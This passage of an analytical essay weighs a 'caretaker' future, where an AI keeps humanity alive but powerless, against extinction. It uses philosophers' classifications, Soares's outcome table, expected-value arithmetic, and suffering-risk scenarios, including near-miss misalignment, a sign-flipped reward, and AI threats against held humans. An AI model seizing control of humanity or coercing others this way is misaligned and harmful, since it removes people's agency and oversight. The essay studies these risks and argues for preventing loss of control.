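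Larger surveys of AI researchers have the same problem. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* quotes a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The word "similarly" makes the answers even harder to interpret, because researchers might count comfortable captivity only if they think it is about as bad as extinction.

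AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* analyses another question, in which researchers divided their probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with extinction as the example of the worst. The median researcher gave the worst outcome 5%. A comfortable life without power could belong in almost any of the five. *P(doom)*, the popular shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, is also ambiguous. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use it for literal extinction, while others include losing control of society.

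Health economists have a method that would suit this ranking better. In a *standard gamble*, they ask a patient to imagine a treatment that will either restore full health or kill, then look for the risk of death at which the patient can't decide whether to take it. Researchers could ask people to choose between a certain caretaker outcome and a gamble that ends in either a flourishing humanity in control or extinction. Give flourishing a value of 1, extinction 0 and the caretaker $u$. If $p$ is the chance that the gamble ends in extinction, a person is undecided when

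$$1 - p = u$$

Someone who would accept at most a 20% risk of extinction to avoid the caretaker outcome values that outcome at 0.8, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the future they are gambling for is 1. Asking people for the highest risk they would accept would show how much better than extinction they think the caretaker outcome is, which matters more for decisions than the ranking alone.

### How Bostrom and Ord classify it

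Bostrom describes four kinds of existential catastrophe in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). In *human extinction*, humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, roughly the most advanced technology possible. In *permanent stagnation*, it survives but never reaches maturity. In *flawed realisation*, it reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have, and this can't be fixed. In *subsequent ruination*, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them permanently.

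A caretaker outcome usually belongs under what Bostrom calls flawed realisation. His examples include a future that has vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some other crucial ingredient. For someone who values agency, the missing ingredient could be agency.

But Bostrom defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which can include AI. His classification therefore depends mostly on what the AI does with the rest of the universe, and hardly on what happens to people on Earth. The outcome might not count as a catastrophe if the AI kept every human as a pet but filled other galaxies with worthwhile lives. It would count as one if the AI filled them with something worthless, however well the humans lived.

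Bostrom's rule of thumb, *maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule can't help choose between a caretaker and extinction when both count as catastrophes. But Bostrom doesn't treat it as absolute, and he allows that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain, which is the form the least-bad argument takes.

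Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, distinguishes three outcomes: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an *unrecoverable dystopia*, in which civilisation remains intact but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He divides dystopias into those nobody wants, those a few people impose on the rest, and those most people want. A world whose people were happy to be kept by an AI caretaker would be closest to the last kind, a desired dystopia.

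It is less clear whether the caretaker outcome is a dystopia. A future with eight billion healthy and contented people is hard to describe as having "little or no value", unless it is compared with everything humanity might otherwise have achieved. Anyone who calls this future a dystopia therefore has to say how much of humanity's potential has been lost.

### Soares's scale of outcomes

*Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (Soares, 2022) gives a finer scale, with seven classes that apply to the whole region of the universe humanity could reach. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger assembled and expanded the essay from an earlier draft and their conversations. Soares gave rough odds for each class under several assumptions and stressed that the numbers were off the cuff. The table converts two sets of these odds into percentages.

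| Class | What it means | If people build misaligned superintelligence | If people never build superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | About 0 | 3% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the region with glorious human civilisations | About 0 | 15% |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | About 0 | 21% |
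| Conscious Meh | Worse than that but no worse than nothing, with a lot of conscious experience | 10% | 15% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 90% | 42% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than nothing | About 0 | 3% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | About 0 | About 0 |

The scale has no class for the caretaker outcome. If an AI kept eight billion people happy on Earth and turned the rest of the reachable universe into lifeless machinery, the outcome would be an Unconscious Meh, because there would be very little conscious experience for a region that size. A universe in which the AI had killed everyone would be in the same class. Most people would find this strange, but it follows from judging a future by the whole region.

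The odds in the last column look poor because Soares gives an 80% chance that people without superintelligence would eventually lose their part of the universe to aliens or an alien-built AI. If humans kept control, they would have about an 82% chance of one of the two utopias by his estimates. He still thinks giving up superintelligence forever would be a terrible mistake, because an aligned one could produce a far better future. He finds it plausible that such an AI would set some guardrails and hand many choices back to people.

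### Three ways to compare the caretaker with extinction

Soares and Shulman disagree because they count different things. The following numbers are illustrative, but they show how much the answer depends on what one counts.

Suppose first that only people now alive count, and that each of the eight billion would have 40 more good years under a caretaker. That comes to

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 40 = 3.2 \times 10^{11}$$

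or 320 billion years of good life, compared with none if everyone dies tomorrow. A critic who thinks a year without control over the shared future is worth only half as much still gets 160 billion. Under this view the caretaker is far better than extinction, and better medicine would widen the gap.

Flourishing in control would be better still, but perhaps not by much. If self-government made each year a quarter more valuable, the total would be 400 billion. The caretaker outcome would then be worth 0.8 of the best outcome, and people would have reason to accept at most a 20% chance of extinction to avoid it. These figures assume that everybody survives. If the AI kept a zoo of 5,000 people, their total would be 200,000 years, so on this view Levin's zoo would rank almost level with extinction, which is also where he ranks it.

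Suppose that value is proportional to the resources that go into worthwhile lives, whoever lives them. If the caretaker leaves humans a billionth of the cosmic endowment and does nothing valuable with the rest, its outcome is worth $10^{-9}$ of the best one. Extinction is worth 0, so the caretaker outcome is only slightly better than extinction.

The caretaker outcome and extinction are nearly equal only when both are compared with what humanity could have had. Bostrom cites a lower bound of $10^{34}$ years of biological human life in the accessible universe. A future with a billionth of that would still contain $10^{25}$ years, about thirty trillion times the total for people now alive. Such a future is trivial as a proportion of what was possible, but calling it trivial may mislead readers into thinking that trillions of happy lives don't matter.

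The view also has consequences that few people would accept. With $u = 10^{-9}$, anyone who followed it strictly would prefer a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of flourishing to a certain caretaker. One way to avoid this is to say that extra resources add less and less value. If a fraction $r$ of the endowment produces value $r^a$, the caretaker is worth

$$\left(10^{-9}\right)^a$$

With $a = 1$ this is a billionth, but with $a = 0.1$ it is about 0.13, and the 99% gamble becomes a bad one. Nobody knows the right value of $a$. It doesn't affect which of the two outcomes ranks higher, but it greatly changes the size of the gap between them.

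A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes and people sometimes appeal to, gives little support to the view that even a small human zoo is far better than extinction. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and the third was much greater than the difference between the first two, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and their descendants could go on to do a great deal over a very long history. In a permanent zoo the descendants could do very little, so most of his reason would not apply.

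Others don't think about the future as a sum. Bostrom also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. That project includes the search for knowledge, the attempt to build a better society, cultural traditions, and the hope that one's grandchildren will have grandchildren. A caretaker could keep the traditions and the family lines going for a very long time, but the search for knowledge and the building of a better society would mostly pass to the AI. On Adams's view, the caretaker outcome is clearly better than extinction and also a serious loss, though his view gives no way to calculate how serious.

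The remaining comparison takes account of the chance that care goes wrong. Let a caretaker world be worth 1, extinction 0 and a world of mass suffering −100. If $q$ is the chance that a caretaker turns into the suffering world, its expected value is

$$(1-q) \times 1 + q \times (-100) = 1 - 101q$$

This is above 0, the value of extinction, only while $q$ is below $\tfrac{1}{101}$, or about 1%. If the suffering world is only ten times as bad as the caretaker world is good, the limit rises to $\tfrac{1}{11}$, or about 9%.

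The figure of −100 may be much too small in magnitude for someone who also counts resources. A caretaker that devotes a billionth of the endowment to people produces a correspondingly small amount of good, but a future that went wrong could use far more. If it used a thousandth to produce suffering, and suffering counted only as much as happiness, that future would be a million times as bad as the caretaker world was good. Its probability would then have to stay below about one in a million.

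But an AI that killed everyone could also go on to cause suffering, in digital minds for example, so extinction shouldn't automatically score 0. If the chance of this is $q_E$, the caretaker is the better outcome when

$$q < \frac{1 + 100q_E}{101}$$

If $q_E$ is 5%, care can carry a risk of up to 5.9%. The comparison therefore depends on the *extra* risk of suffering from keeping humans alive. With these values, the limit on that extra risk stays at 1% or slightly less.

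### How care could turn into suffering

There are reasons to take seriously the idea that a caring AI might cause more suffering than an indifferent one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on suffering risks, makes a modest case for concern in *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. It points out that nobody can confidently rule out scenarios in which AI goes badly and also produces large amounts of suffering. Work on the subject describes several ways this could happen.

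An AI whose aims are almost right could cause mass suffering. Soares, writing about aliens, thinks a mind that shares some of our values is more likely than a completely foreign one to produce very good futures and also very bad ones, because it is more likely to do something with conscious beings. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has little reason to create anyone who can suffer, but one that aims for people to exist and has a slightly wrong idea of what is good for them might create trillions and keep them in a state they hate. Writers on suffering risks call this a *near miss*.

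A small mistake can have a large effect when it reverses a goal. In 2019 OpenAI described a training run in which a coding error flipped the sign of a language model's reward. The model was being trained on people's ratings of its text, so it learned to write whatever they rated worst. Its English stayed fluent but was all obscene, and the researchers were asleep and noticed only when the run had finished. That model was easy to stop, but people might have no way to stop a superintelligence with a similar fault in its care for humans.

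Another danger is that rivals could exploit the caretaker's concern for humans by threatening to harm them. For example, a rival AI could threaten to create a billion human minds and torture them unless the caretaker gives up a star it controls. This threat would be useless against an AI with no interest in humans. A caretaker could adopt a firm policy of never giving in, which would leave rivals little to gain from threats. But a rival might not believe in the policy, or might carry out its threat to make the next one more convincing.

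Some researchers have suggested giving an AI a *surrogate goal*, which means making it care as much about preventing something harmless, such as the creation of a certain pattern of metal plates, as it does about preventing suffering. A rival would then have as much to gain by threatening to make the plates as by threatening to cause suffering, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. This works only if the rival is willing to make that threat instead and the AI doesn't eventually drop a goal it has no other reason to hold.

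Open conflict could cause suffering even if no AI made threats. AIs at war might run huge numbers of simulations to predict one another, and some of the simulated minds might be conscious. The AIs might also stop spending resources on anybody's comfort. A caretaker at peace could cause similar suffering if it used conscious digital workers to look after its humans.

Soares puts the chance of each dystopia at about zero if the AI is misaligned, but he rounds down anything below 0.5%, so their combined chance could be almost 1%. In the example above, care stops being better than extinction at roughly that level. His estimate also covers all futures with a misaligned AI. If suffering is concentrated in the minority of those futures where the AI keeps conscious beings around, the chance within that minority could be several times higher. These estimates are too rough to establish whether a caretaker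 would be better than extinction.

The answer also depends on how much weight suffering should get. Ord distinguishes several positions. On the most extreme, only suffering counts, so happy lives under a caretaker add nothing and a painless extinction would be better than any future that contained pain. On others, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh suffering, or suffering beyond a certain amount. On the mildest, suffering gets extra weight, but enough happiness can outweigh it. After accounting for his uncertainty about which moral view is right, the philosopher William MacAskill gives bad things roughly four to ten times the weight of good ones.

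A developer might try to make the caretaker outcome more likely as a fallback by giving an AI some concern for humans. Even slight concern might save billions of lives, according to Christiano's argument, but according to the near-miss argument, it could lead to outcomes worse than death if it is badly aimed. The developer would therefore need some evidence about what the AI was concerned with.

### Survival can lose most of the value

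The first-ranked outcome, "a flourishing humanity in control", needs as much scrutiny as the second because it combines two things. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that people could easily have control without much flourishing. He separates *Surviving*, the chance of avoiding a future with almost no value, from *Flourishing*, the value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the best it could feasibly achieve.

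To illustrate, he supposes that the chance of surviving this century is 80% and that a surviving humanity would achieve 10% of the possible value, which is close to what he believes. Making survival certain would then add

$$(1 - 0.8) \times 0.1 = 0.02$$

or 2% of the value of the best future. Making any surviving future perfect, with the chance of survival unchanged, would add

$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.72$$

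or 72%, which is 36 times as much. He doesn't conclude that survival matters less in practice, because improving Flourishing may be much harder. He thinks the two kinds of work are of roughly equal priority.

The 10% is a judgement that has changed over time. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in the same series by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, says MacAskill once put the figure below 1%, later raised it to nearly 10%, and then settled on between 5% and 10%. The figures are low because only a narrow range of futures may be near-best. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* compares such a future to an island that a ship may miss, and MacAskill suggests that a society like ours without its obvious flaws could still fall far short of the best.

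MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive, so he groups the caretaker outcome with extinction as having near-zero value. But he doesn't think AI rule in itself makes a future bad. He and Moorhouse allow that a society run by AIs could reach a near-best future if the AIs arrived at the right moral view and wanted to act on it. In that case, a future with humans as pets could be worth more than one where humans kept control but wasted most of the future's potential value. People who think human agency matters in itself will resist this conclusion, but they would need to say how much value agency adds.

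One of the essays' reasons for pessimism is that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so a bad result on one greatly lowers the total. An invented caretaker world that scores 1 for wellbeing and 0.1 for agency is worth 0.1 if the scores are multiplied, but 0.55 if they are averaged. Krook's view resembles multiplying, while someone who compares a pet's life with a good holiday is probably averaging. Much of the disagreement over whether the caretaker outcome is nearly as bad as extinction or about half as good as freedom could come from how people combine these factors.

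### Does the label weaken efforts to avoid the outcome?

Some people worry that calling an outcome "least bad" will make it easier to accept. The AI developer whom Teslo met judged kind rule by AI better than death, and he kept building AI. Ball's "silent consensus" describes a similar attitude. If enough people in the industry decide that kind rule by AI is the best anyone can hope for, they may stop working on ways to keep humans in control, which would make that outcome more likely.

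The effect need not involve any resignation or laziness. Suppose flourishing is worth 1, extinction 0, and waiting for safer methods 0.9, since something else might go wrong in the meantime. A developer who thinks failure means extinction should go ahead only if the chance of success $s$ is above 90%. A developer who thinks failure means a caretaker worth 0.5 should go ahead when

$$s + 0.5(1 - s) > 0.9, \quad \text{that is, when } s > 0.8$$

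The developer now accepts a 20% chance of failure instead of 10% because it believes failure would be less bad, and that conclusion follows from the belief.

Any mistake is in the belief about what failure would lead to. The caretaker outcome isn't more likely just because it is better than extinction, and researchers disagree widely about the odds that humans would be spared. If half of failures ended in extinction, the average failure would be worth 0.25, and the developer would need about an 87% chance of success. A developer who assumed that failure would lead to the caretaker outcome because it is better than death would be taking far too much risk.

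Defenders of the ranking can reply that the same facts are a good reason to stop, as both comments on LessWrong conclude. One compares superintelligence to a diagnosis of advanced cancer and supports a halt because even a few extra years are precious. Luck's comparison with boarding a plane supports the same conclusion.

There is a little evidence from climate policy, where people have long worried that discussing a fallback would weaken efforts to prevent the problem. In a German experiment, Christine Merk and colleagues told some participants about a scheme to cool the Earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Those participants spent more on offsetting carbon emissions than the others did, perhaps because the fallback alarmed them. But they were members of the public with nothing to gain from higher emissions, whereas an AI company has a strong commercial reason to treat "least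 bad" as "good enough".

The outcomes are worth comparing. If humans lost control of AI, whether eight billion people then lived or died would matter enormously to them, and anyone still able to influence the AI would need to know which results to try for. People can make this comparison and still put nearly all their effort into preventing the loss of control, provided they don't treat the existence of a second-best outcome as evidence that they will get it.
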